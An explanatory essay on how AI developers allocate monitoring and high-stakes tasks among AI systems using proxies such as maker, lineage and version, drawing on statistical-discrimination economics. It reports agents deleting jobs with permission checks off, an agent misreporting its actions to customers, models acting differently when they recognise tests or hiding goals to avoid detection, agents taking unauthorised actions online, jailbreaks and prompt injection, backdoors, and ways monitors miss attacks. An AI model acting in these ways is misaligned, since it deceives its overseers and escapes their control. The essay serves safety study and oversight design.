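# Allocating monitoring and high-stakes tasks across AI systems by proxies for trustworthiness

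## What developers must decide and what they can observe

Companies that develop artificial intelligence run many AI systems at once and must decide how far to rely on each one. An AI system here means a model together with the instructions, tools, permissions and safeguards with which it runs in one deployment. Developers decide how closely to monitor each system by having people or other models review what it does and sometimes the reasoning it writes down as it works. They also decide which systems to trust with high-stakes tasks, where one failure does far more harm than one success does good. For both decisions, they would like to know a system's trustworthiness, meaning the probability that it behaves as authorised on a given kind of task. They cannot measure that probability directly, so they use proxies, which are observable traits such as who made the model, which version it is,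 or its access tier (the level of permissions and safeguards under which it runs). Economists have studied similar decisions since the early 1970s, mostly in hiring, and call this practice statistical discrimination.

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). (An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) A growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. On August 7, OpenAI confined a new model, Astra, to research environments with higher security because of preliminary evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The restriction covered every Astra agent, regardless of what that agent had done. In the following week, the number of processors allotted to Astra-class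 models fell by 59.2 percent in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, and increases for other classes of model offset about 85 percent of that loss.

A developer might have three model families, two or three versions of each, and several thousand sessions a day. Most sessions are harmless drafts and searches, but some would change production systems, the live software that customers depend on. The developer must decide which sessions to review closely and which versions may make such changes unattended. Reviewing a session closely takes far more effort than reading its version label, which takes none. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic's automatic filters pass about 50 agent histories a week to its researchers for manual review, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk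 Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document. Developers can't always rely on public reputation instead, because some models have none. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions an internal "Model 2" that Anthropic has no plans to release.

### Why trustworthiness stays hidden

Serious failures are rare, and a test long enough to reveal a common fault will usually miss a rare one. Suppose version A has a serious failure once in 100,000 tasks and version B once in 5,000. A test of 1,000 tasks would show no serious failures 99% of the time for A and 82% of the time for B, so it would most likely show none for either version. Over a million tasks in use, A would produce about 10 serious failures and B about 200.

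*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) offers a partial remedy. It estimates the probability that each query produces the bad behaviour, without waiting for failures to count, and shows that the largest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries. Its forecasts held for volumes up to a thousand times larger than the test. But as *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) explains, if deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test set lacks, and scores on common inputs carry little information about it, no forecaster who sees only the common inputs can predict what happens on the rare ones.

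Developers may also see a failure and be unable to tell whether it was a mistake. The ai.rud.is commentary recounts how an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to launch further agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that this agent was trying to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but it cannot confirm this because it did not log the employee's AI use.

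Models can also behave differently in tests than in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes two ways in which a model that recognises a test can distort the measurement. It may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) uses that term for the difference in a model's behaviour on the same task between tests it recognises and conditions that look like deployment.

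It is unsettled how much models change their behaviour when they suspect a test. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of the hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39 percent of the others. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because the most blatant hazards are both the most likely to look like a test and the easiest to refuse. *SayDo* reports that suspecting a test had no systematic influence on outcomes. It quotes an episode in which the model identified a simulated evaluation in its reasoning, noted that refusing might be correct, and went ahead with a dangerous pour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work on both sides of the question, including a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue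 an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that an evaluation stays reasonably representative if its tasks have the same distribution as those in deployment, because whatever in a task prompts a model to talk of a test will also do so in deployment. Cues that exist only in the test environment can still distort the results. For a developer comparing versions, the worst case is an error that differs in size between versions, since an error that added five points to every score would leave the ranking unchanged. In *SayDo*, most of the episodes with suspicion of a test came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, while the reasoning summaries of Claude Fable 5.2 contained no sign of it, so it seems unwise to assume that the error is equal.

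The harness is the code around a model that controls what information it receives, which tools it can call and who checks its actions. In *The Harness Is the Model*, Huyut (2026) ran four open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters) through 156 cases in a simulated retail bank, each under five harnesses. One model, qwen3.8-flash-next, handled 93.6 percent of cases correctly when a copy of itself reviewed each action, and 82.1 percent when it had to search for the bank's rules. It ranked first of the four with the reviewer and last with the search. For deepseek-v4.1-flash, the harness made no detectable difference. Huyut treats this contrast cautiously because its statistical test fell just short of the usual threshold (p = 0.07), and cites a study of six models by Gringras in which the harness explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in measured safety. The results may differ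 partly because Gringras used question-answering tests while Huyut scored executed actions, but that would not explain a null result for coding agents that Huyut also cites.

Ability shows a similar pattern. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office workflows, Claude Opus 4.8's pass rate ranged from 0.698 to 0.923 across four harnesses, while GLM-5.1's varied by 0.009. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, puts the variation for one fixed model at 20 points or more, about the difference between model generations. These results concern task success rather than authorised behaviour, but they make it hard to treat any score as the property of a model alone.

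Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make this point with the equation B = f(M, S, C), where behaviour (B) depends on the model (M), the scaffolding around it (S, their word for roughly what Huyut calls a harness) and the context of use (C). They imagine two clinics that run identical weights. One passes questions straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about medication and allergies before it answers. Testing the model by itself cannot distinguish the two deployments.

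What a reviewer can observe about an AI system depends on which records the reviewer reads. In an exploratory part of Huyut's experiment, the agent told the customer in 26 percent of rule violations that it had not done what it had just done. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have recorded a correct refusal in those cases.

### The group average and the individual

A developer in this position knows a little about each AI system and more about the groups it belongs to. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, define statistical discrimination as the use of observable characteristics as a proxy for unobservable ones that matter to the outcome. Edmund Phelps set out the idea in "The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism" (1972), which assumes that groups differ, either in average productivity or in how well a test measures it.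 Arrow's *The Theory of Discrimination* (1971, published as a book chapter in 1973) instead shows how groups that start out identical can end up unequal because employers' beliefs about them are self-fulfilling.

Neither theory depends on anyone disliking anyone. Gary Becker's 1957 theory had traced discrimination to a "taste" for avoiding a group, which an employer indulges even though it lowers profits. Once employers can see each worker's productivity, those who discriminate statistically have no further use for the group label, but those with a distaste for the group continue to discriminate. If we extend this distinction to AI, which these economists did not do, a developer who relied on statistics would relax its review of a rival's model as good evidence about that model came in, while a developer who resented the rival would continue the extra review.

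Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, give the estimate its standard form. A test score equals true quality plus a random error. True quality varies around the group's average. If both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, the best estimate of an individual's quality is

estimate = w × own test score + (1 − w) × group average

where

w = variance of true quality ÷ (variance of true quality + variance of test error).

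Variance measures how widely values spread around their average. When members of a group differ a lot and the test is accurate, w is close to 1 and nearly all the weight goes to the individual's score. If the members are much alike or the test is noisy, w is close to 0 and the group average gets most of the weight instead.

Suppose two versions both score 90 on a test of authorised behaviour. One belongs to a group that averages 92, and the other to a group that averages 80.

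| | Estimate, group average 92 | Estimate, group average 80 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.5 | 91 | 85 | 6 |
| w = 0.9 | 90.2 | 89 | 1.2 |

The scores are identical in both rows, but group membership counts for less when the individual evidence is better. If errors are independent from one test run to the next, averaging nine runs raises w from 0.5 to 0.9, because it cuts the error variance to a ninth. Averaging does not remove errors that recur in every run. Aigner and Cain note that a constant error for one group does no harm, since a simple adjustment removes it, but the adjustment requires knowing how large the error is. A developer whose model recognises tests does not know that. If the model recognised the test in all nine runs, averaging them would raise the calculated w without reducing the error caused by that recognition.

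Group membership can matter even when the averages are equal. Suppose both groups average 80, but the test is good for one (w = 0.9) and poor for the other (w = 0.5), as it might be for a model family that the developer's tests were not designed for. A score of 90 then gives an estimate of 89 in the first group and 85 in the second, and a score of 70 gives 71 and 75. The poorer test pulls estimates closer to the group average, so it underrates the group's best members and overrates its worst. Aigner and Cain add that a risk-averse employer will pay the poorly measured group less on average, because its estimates are less certain.

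The estimate is right on average across the group but wrong for most of its members. If the group averages 80 and w is 0.5, a version whose true quality is 92 will have an average estimate of 86 over many tests, six points too low. A version whose true quality is 72 will average 76, four points too high. Aigner and Cain regard such errors as inevitable wherever knowledge is imperfect. They reserve the term "group discrimination" for cases in which a group's average pay is out of proportion to its average productivity, though whether that is the right test of fairness is disputed. They also object to the common definition of statistical discrimination as judging people by their group "rather than" by their own characteristics. They ask whether a test score is a person's own characteristic or just places that person in the group of people with that score.

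Deciding which group's average to use is a bigger problem for AI systems, because each system belongs to many groups at once, such as those from the same maker, in the same model family, or at the same access tier. The average might be 92 for one group and 80 for another, and the formula does not specify which to use.

### How far the comparison with workers goes

According to Fang and Moro, Arrow's argument requires that an employer can see group membership for free, must pay to find out an individual's true productivity, and starts with some belief about how productivity is distributed in each group. Developers are in the same position with AI systems. They can see the version in the log, must spend money and time on review, and have expectations from earlier releases.

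Aigner and Cain assume that employers estimate group averages without bias, because employers can measure performance after hiring and competition drives out those who keep making mistakes. A developer can likewise measure an AI system's everyday quality. But a failure that occurs once in 100,000 tasks may give the developer nothing to measure until it has done damage, so the developer can hold a wrong belief about a version for as long as that version is in use. A bell curve also describes such failures poorly, so the estimate is best used for average conduct on common tasks.

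Unlike workers in the same group, all copies of one model version share the same weights, the numbers that training leaves in a model. Under the same harness and on the same kind of task, they have the same true quality, so the variance within the group is zero, and so is w. The group average is then each copy's quality, and a developer can learn about one session by testing another. But mistakes no longer cancel out, as they do for an employer who hires a thousand people from one group and overrates some while underrating others. A developer who overrates one version overrates it in every one of a thousand sessions. Different tools and instructions bring the variance back, so the version label alone is seldom enough to determine a copy's quality.

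Workers also stay long enough to earn a reputation, whereas AI versions are replaced within months. The ai.rud.is commentary of August 2026 discusses Claude Fable 5, and by November *SayDo* was testing Fable 5.2. Evidence about one version applies imperfectly to its successor. In Huyut's bank, the older deepseek-v4-flash varied by 8.3 points across harnesses, a significant effect, while its successor, deepseek-v4.1-flash, varied by 1.9.

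Developers can change a disposition they distrust in a model, then run the model through the same thousand situations to check whether the change worked. An employer can train a worker but cannot do this. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* proposes something similar, which is to fine-tune a model so that its scores on a small test set predict its worst scores in a much larger deployment set. Developers can also make an AI system more trustworthy by changing what surrounds the model, while its maker, version and weights stay the same. For example, Anthropic reports in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

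## What a model's origin says about it

NVIDIA, an American company, made AceReason-Nemotron-7B by further training a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. DeepSeek had started from one of the Qwen models made by Alibaba, which is also Chinese. Anyone can download NVIDIA's model and run it on their own servers, where none of the three companies can see what it does. Its country of origin could be the United States or China, depending on why someone needs to know.

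A label such as "Chinese model" combines several facts that bear on different risks. Provenance means who made and released a model, and where. Lineage means the earlier models and training data it was derived from. Neither determines who runs the model from day to day.

| Fact about the model | Risks it bears on | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher and its jurisdiction | Legal liability, sanctions, orders from a government | Company records |
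| Who hosts the model and can update it | Leaked data, loss of service, unannounced changes | Contracts, network logs |
| Lineage | Inherited faults, biases and hidden triggers | Documentation, comparisons of weights or answers, behavioural tests |

The power to update a model can help as well as harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o in April 2025 after outsiders found it too flattering. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, because users already had copies of the weights.

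### Nemotron and Qwen

*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) compared NVIDIA's Nemotron models with Alibaba's Qwen models to test whether a model's ancestry remains detectable after another company has retrained and renamed it. Cisco, which sells security products for AI, and VAIL, which makes software for fingerprinting models, ran the study. Both companies were testing their own tools, and both stand to gain if customers decide that a publisher's name is not enough.

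Nemotron models suit such a test because NVIDIA discloses which weights they started from, so the researchers knew the right answers in advance. Some started from Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own models.

Cisco's Model Provenance Kit computes five measures of similarity directly from the models' weights and combines them into one score for each pair of models. VAIL's tool runs each model on a fixed set of inputs and builds a linear approximation of how the model turned them into outputs. It then lists the sizes of the approximation's eigenvalues and compares the lists of different models.

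For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the 15 most similar models in Cisco's catalogue of 184 and the 100 most similar in VAIL's catalogue of 1,159, then counted how many were Qwen models. If Nemotron models were no more similar to Qwen models than to others, Qwen's share of these matches would roughly equal its share of the catalogue.

| Starting weights of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours, Cisco | Qwen share of neighbours, VAIL |
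|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| *Qwen's share of the catalogue* | *12.0%* | *14.9%* |

Nemotron models with Qwen weights had 1.74 times the expected share of Qwen neighbours by Cisco's method and 1.89 times by VAIL's. In a neighbourhood of 15, that means about three Qwen models instead of two. The evidence is weaker for all Nemotron models together. VAIL's ratio was 1.46, and Cisco's was 1.27 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.99 to 1.56, which includes the ratio of 1 expected if there were no effect.

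Google's and Meta's models served as a comparison, since neither company has disclosed any direct use of Qwen weights. Google's models had the expected share of Qwen neighbours in VAIL's catalogue and 0.81 times the expected share in Cisco's. Meta's had 0.15 times the expected share in VAIL's and 0.30 times in Cisco's. The large number of Qwen models in the catalogues therefore can't explain the Nemotron result by itself. But Chang and colleagues do not treat these families as proven independent of Qwen, because a company's documentation may be incomplete.

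The two methods give different results for the Nemotron models that started from NVIDIA's own weights. Cisco's method put their Qwen share level with Qwen's share of the catalogue, while VAIL's put it well above that. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could make a model behave like Qwen without sharing its weights. The researchers suggest this kind of explanation but can't rule out that the difference comes from the catalogues or the methods.

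These averages are weak evidence about any one model. By VAIL's method, Qwen's share ranged from 0 to 54 percent among Nemotron models with Qwen weights and from 1 to 38 percent among those with NVIDIA weights, so a model at 25 percent could easily belong to either group. Chang and colleagues also warn that the catalogues are curated selections, that several of the models are close variants of each other, and that the ancestry labels depend on public documentation. They did not test whether any fault or bias was passed on with the weights.

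### How lineage tests work

Repositories often publish a developer's account of a model's ancestry without checking it. As Cisco notes in promoting its tool, a developer can claim to have trained a model from scratch when it is a modified copy of another. To catch this, a tester needs a yes-or-no answer, with a known error rate, to whether one particular model derives from another.

If the weights of a model and its possible parent are both public, a tool can compare them directly. Retraining usually leaves enough of the parent's structure in place to detect the resemblance. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), Cisco's toolkit misclassified 4 of 111 pairs of models. All four involved an extreme change, such as compressing a 12-layer model to 4 layers.

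Many commercial models keep their weights secret, so a tester can only examine their answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *STEMMA*, look for mistakes that a model shares with its suspected parent. They ask the parent 3,000 multiple-choice questions four times each, with the options in a different order each time. They keep questions on which the parent consistently and confidently picks the same wrong option, and prefer those on which an unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake. The best 40 questions become the parent's fingerprint. The suspected descendant then answers these 40 in all four orders, and its score is the share of the 160 answers that match the parent's wrong choice.

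In one illustration, the parent model was Qwen-2.5-7B. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of it made the same choice as the parent on 39 of 40 selected questions. Qwen3-1.7B did so on only 10. Zhang and colleagues class Qwen3-1.7B as unrelated to the parent, although the two share a publisher and family name.

The tester must choose a score above which to call two models related. A higher threshold wrongly links fewer unrelated models but misses more descendants. Zhang and colleagues set theirs so that 1 percent of unrelated pairs would be wrongly called related, and detected 87.8 percent of the related pairs. Four older methods detected between 7 and 19 percent at the same false-positive rate. When every method used plain text prompts, the best older method reached 81.6 percent and *STEMMA* 89.8 percent, so much of the gap came from the format of the prompts. There were 672 unrelated pairs,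 so a 1 percent rate amounts to about seven false positives, a small number for estimating how often a rare error occurs.

Even a 1 percent error rate can produce many false accusations. Suppose a government agency screens 1,000 models for Qwen ancestry and 10 of them have it. At these rates, the test would flag about 9 of those 10 and about 10 of the other 990, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. If the agency excluded every flagged model, it would drop about 10 suppliers whose models have no Qwen ancestry. Zhang and colleagues warn of the legal and reputational harm from such errors and advise against using a score as the only basis for attribution or enforcement.

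Two models can also resemble each other because they learned from the same text. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 250 prompts to 32 models and measured how much their most likely next words overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with no documented relationship averaged 0.22. Fine-tuned models and their parents averaged 0.39, while models that shared only their training data averaged 0.48. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the last two figures were almost equal, at 0.33 and 0.35. There were only three pairs of each kind, though the researchers found the same effect of shared data in models from other organisations. For five models with a known parent, the method always ranked the parent among the two most similar candidates, but ranked it first only once.

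### Whether a remote service runs the model it claims

A developer that rents a model over the internet may not get the model the provider advertised. The provider can save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed copy.

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) checks for this by asking models for a random number, colour or city. Models answer such questions unevenly, and each has its own pattern of preferred answers. When asked in English for a number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max gave 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. Bruckner gave ten such tasks in four languages to 165 models, for about $34 in total, and compared how often each answer came up.

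The test had an equal error rate of 7.3 percent, meaning that at one setting it wrongly rejects 7.3 percent of genuine models and wrongly accepts the same share of impostors. Bruckner estimated the rate by splitting each model's answers in half and comparing the halves, which is easier than comparing answers from two providers. For 10 of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, the two providers' answers differed more than the answers of some pairs of different models. He also found that a flagship model that one vendor marketed as its own was about as close to an open Qwen model as a model normally is to itself. He does not accuse anyone of fraud, since an update or an authorised compression could also change the answers.

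Innocent settings can have large effects too. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. *DISTDNA* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that lowering it from 1.0 to 0.8 changed a model's fingerprint slightly more than switching to another model in the same family typically would. The paper's method samples several responses to each prompt and compares them with references collected at different settings. It identified the right model out of 115 in 81 percent of cases, or 90 percent with a trained classifier. The right model was always among the 115, but a real provider might be running an uncatalogued model.

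Different fingerprinting methods can also disagree about the same model. NVIDIA made Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1.5 from Llama weights, but Bruckner's test placed it closer to Qwen than to any Llama model. The Cisco and VAIL study included the same model in its Llama group. By VAIL's method, no model in that group had more than 18 percent Qwen neighbours, only slightly above the 14.9 percent for the whole catalogue. Bruckner concludes that heavy retraining can overwrite the signs of a model's ancestry.

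A dishonest provider can also run the right model during the test and a cheaper one afterwards. *Trust from afar*, which tried such tests on variants of the small model GPT-2, concludes that no statistical test can rule this out on its own. It proposes that providers attach a zero-knowledge proof to each response. This is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced the response, and checking it does not require seeing the weights.

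### What descendants inherit

A model's lineage matters for trust only if traits pass from a model to those derived from it. Chang and colleagues cite three studies of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a trigger is present. Kurita and colleagues (2020) altered a model's weights so that a backdoor survived later fine-tuning. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained deceptive behaviour into models and found that it could survive safety training. Cheng and colleagues (2024) built backdoors that passed from a teacher model to a student trained to imitate it. In all three studies, the researchers tried to make the behaviour persist, so the results show that inheritance is possible but not how often it happens by accident.

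Cloud, Le and colleagues found a less obvious way for one model to pass traits to another in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered the output so that only numbers remained, and trained a "student" model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal far more often than before. Harmful tendencies could spread in the same way from a teacher trained to misbehave. But the effect appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or closely matched ones. Their mathematical explanation is that when two models start from the same weights, a small training step towards the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's.

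Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* that the effect was fragile. It depended on a few words or digits where teachers with different traits would have chosen differently, and paraphrasing the prompts usually suppressed it.

If these results carry over to commercial training, data generated by Qwen models would pose more of this risk to a Nemotron model built on Qwen weights than to one built on Llama weights. The publisher's name would not reveal this difference, and a record of weights alone would not either, because the trait is transmitted through training data. Under the definition Cisco uses for its tool, training on another model's synthetic data does not by itself count as provenance.

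Good traits may be less durable than backdoors. Casper and colleagues report that even harmless fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a relatively safe model, and that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards. Descent from a trustworthy parent is therefore weak evidence that a model is trustworthy. If the parent has a known backdoor, though, there is good reason to examine the whole family. Cisco points out that a company that lists its models only by publisher may not know which ones to examine.

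### Restrictions on Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compared the behaviour of DeepSeek's models with that of models from OpenAI and Anthropic in its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025). When evaluators planted malicious instructions in material that an agent would read during its task, agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow them than agents running the American models. With a common jailbreak (a prompt meant to get round a model's safeguards), the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many of the Chinese government's false or misleading narratives as the American models did.

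Origin probably explains the last result better than the others. Chinese rules require public AI services to produce content in line with the state's values, so a Chinese developer has a legal reason to train a model that way. Being easy to hijack has no such legal cause. It more likely reflects how much safety training the developer did, and the next version might not have this weakness. The comparison also included only one Chinese developer and two American ones, too few to estimate an average for either country.

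A developer can download DeepSeek's weights and test how easily the model is hijacked. In the weighted estimate that economists use for statistical discrimination, good evidence about one version leaves little weight for its group's average. Backdoors are harder to test for, because a tester who doesn't know the trigger may see nothing wrong. *Trust from afar* includes a backdoored model that passed every ordinary test and failed on a single query once testers used probes designed around triggers. Suspicion of the maker might reasonably count for more here, but it would have to apply to any model built on that maker's weights, whoever publishes it. A rule against Chinese publishers would miss AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which Nvidia built on a DeepSeek model.

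Several governments have restricted DeepSeek for reasons that have little to do with how its models behave. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after judging that the company had not adequately explained how it handled the data. In February 2025 Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems. The department cited the amount of data DeepSeek collects and the risk that a foreign government could demand that data.

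There is a good case for rules of this kind. Testing a model cannot show what a government will later order its publisher to do. A hosted model might pass every behavioural test while its publisher is legally required to hand over users' prompts. The risk in that case is the publisher's exposure to such orders, so jurisdiction is not a proxy for it. Jurisdiction is also much easier to establish than lineage. Chang and colleagues accept that sanctions, procurement preferences and industrial policy may use a publisher's home country directly, without any claim about how the publisher's models behave.

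The argument is weaker for a downloaded model. If an agency runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers, with no connection to the company, DeepSeek has no prompts to hand over and cannot switch the model off. Possible backdoors might still justify a ban, but the agency would then need evidence about the model's lineage and behaviour. An American company that sends its users' data to a host abroad can create the risk that worried Australia, wherever its model was made.

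### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used a supply-chain rule against an American company. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security on February 27 and March 3. They also told all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military.

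The Pentagon had used Claude in military operations since 2024 when it designated the model's developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an order in which the federal appeals court traced the designation to a refusal by Anthropic. According to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog, the company had declined to lift two restrictions on Claude's use, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance of American citizens. In a statement quoted in Military Times' *Pentagon says it is labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk 'effective immediately'* (2026), the Pentagon objected to a vendor inserting itself into the chain of command by "restricting the lawful use of a critical capability."

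This is an unusual ground for the label, which more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Federal law has defined supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and the Pentagon did not allege in its statement that Claude contained anything hidden. A group of former defence and national security officials, including former CIA director Michael Hayden, called the decision a profound departure from the law's purpose.

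The courts have disagreed, partly because they were reviewing different designations, which Anthropic's appeal brief (2026) says fall under separate statutes. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked one of them in March. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes the judge as finding no support in the statute for the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential adversary. The same court's summary judgment order later described the government's record as "slim". The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that the court found "ample support" for the label, with one judge dissenting.

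Whether the label matches Claude's behaviour depends on whose authorisation counts. If the military authorises a task that the supplier's terms forbid, it can't rely on the system for that task, however well the system performs on others. A commander has good reason to want to know this before an operation begins, but the Pentagon could learn it by reading the contract. The ban on contractors also covered work such as drafting invoices, and the supplier's restrictions give no reason to expect Claude to make mistakes or act deceptively there.

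*Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) describes an administration not entirely aligned on Anthropic in early September. Business Today reports that Anthropic expanded its government business despite the blacklist, through a new agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of federal agencies. An agency that will never ask for autonomous weapons need not worry about a dispute over them, but any agency using Claude would have reason to worry about a backdoor in its weights.

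## What a model's version and capability level say about it

A supplier keeps the same model name from one release to the next, but a developer that knows the old version well may know little about the new one. If the two versions are similar, much of the old evidence still applies and the developer can spend less on new tests. If they differ in an important way, the developer may be trusting the new version because of the old one's good record.

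### The continuity argument

In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic (2025) argued that evidence about one model partly carries over to the next if the company builds both to similar designs and trains them at similar scales. The report assesses the risk that misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4 would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic describes the differences between Opus 4 and its immediate predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, as moderate.

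Anthropic knew Sonnet 3.7 well. Customers used it very widely, and the company's staff used it for coding on research infrastructure. Researchers inside and outside Anthropic had spent at least several person-years looking for signs of misaligned objectives and had found no viable attempt at sabotage. When testers tried to make the model scheme, it schemed clumsily. Its behaviour also didn't change in any major way between internal tests and high-stakes use, though it probably would have if the model had been behaving well only for its testers.

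Opus 4 could have been dangerous and escaped notice only if it had become good at concealment in one moderate step from Sonnet 3.7, which was bad at it. Anthropic considers this very unlikely, though it claims only partial reassurance. The argument also depends on Anthropic having judged Sonnet 3.7 correctly. If Anthropic had missed a fault in Sonnet 3.7, the continuity between the models would have made it more confident that Opus 4 lacked the fault too.

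Anthropic acknowledges that alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning. It therefore lists changes that would put the report's conclusions in doubt for a later model until someone investigated further.

| What changes in the new model | When the old conclusions come into doubt |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | At least 5 times as many episodes as the previous covered model |
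| Pretraining | Gains equivalent to 5 times the computing power |
| Reasoning ability | An improvement worth at least three months of progress at the early-2025 frontier |
| Fine-tuning | Almost any new run, except a small patch using under 5 percent of the earlier fine-tuning compute |
| Skill at sabotage | Less than half of Opus 4's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests |

Anthropic decided that its report covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was more capable, and both excluded models recognised tests more often. Both came out before Anthropic finalised the report, so by then its conclusions no longer applied to Anthropic's newest models. Even for Opus 4.1, Anthropic first ran an alignment audit rather than relying on resemblance alone, though continuity between the models allowed a lighter version.

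### When the next version is a large step

By April 2026, Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that exceeded its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in capability by more than earlier releases had exceeded theirs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) therefore gave continuity less weight, but still gave it some because Anthropic judged that the two models were still similar in the parts of their development that matter most for alignment.

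A jump in capability is especially damaging to this argument, which relies on older models having been bad at hiding things. A lack of warning signs could mean that a model has no dangerous goals or that it hides them well, and testers find the second possibility harder to rule out when the model is good at concealment. Anthropic concedes that a model might decide it could not risk getting caught and do nothing suspicious for many months after release, though it considers this very unlikely for models up to the level of Opus 4.6. It has trained misaligned models on purpose and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce subtle or coherent misalignment. But it ran those experiments on Sonnet 4 models, and says that Mythos Preview's much greater capability limits how far the results apply.

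The safeguards around the model may also be out of date. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three methods of hazard analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to a generic AI developer. One hazard they identify is a "model swap discontinuity", in which the developer installs a new model that immediately behaves differently, while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old one. Reviewers might keep the same alert thresholds, and the agent might still receive the old standing instructions. They conclude that a developer must be able to detect such a mismatch, and then either improve the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing safeguards can handle.

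According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code*, OpenAI monitors around 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic. Even a monitor that read every session could miss a new kind of fault if it looked only for the old model's faults. In one test in Anthropic's pilot report, a monitor based on Sonnet 3.7 caught 70 percent of the attacks, but Sonnet 3.7 had also generated those attacks. A later model might misbehave in ways that Sonnet 3.7 would not have produced and that the monitor would miss.

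Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and did not confirm that any developer has this problem. A similar problem occurred at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people on the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had accepted the risk of open internet access for earlier generations of models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

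### What a clean test can rule out

A developer that doubts continuity has to test the new version afresh, and will often find no serious failures. Suppose each run has the same probability p of a failure, independently of the others. The probability of n clean runs is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95 percent upper bound on p, we look for the failure rate at which a clean test would happen only 5 percent of the time:

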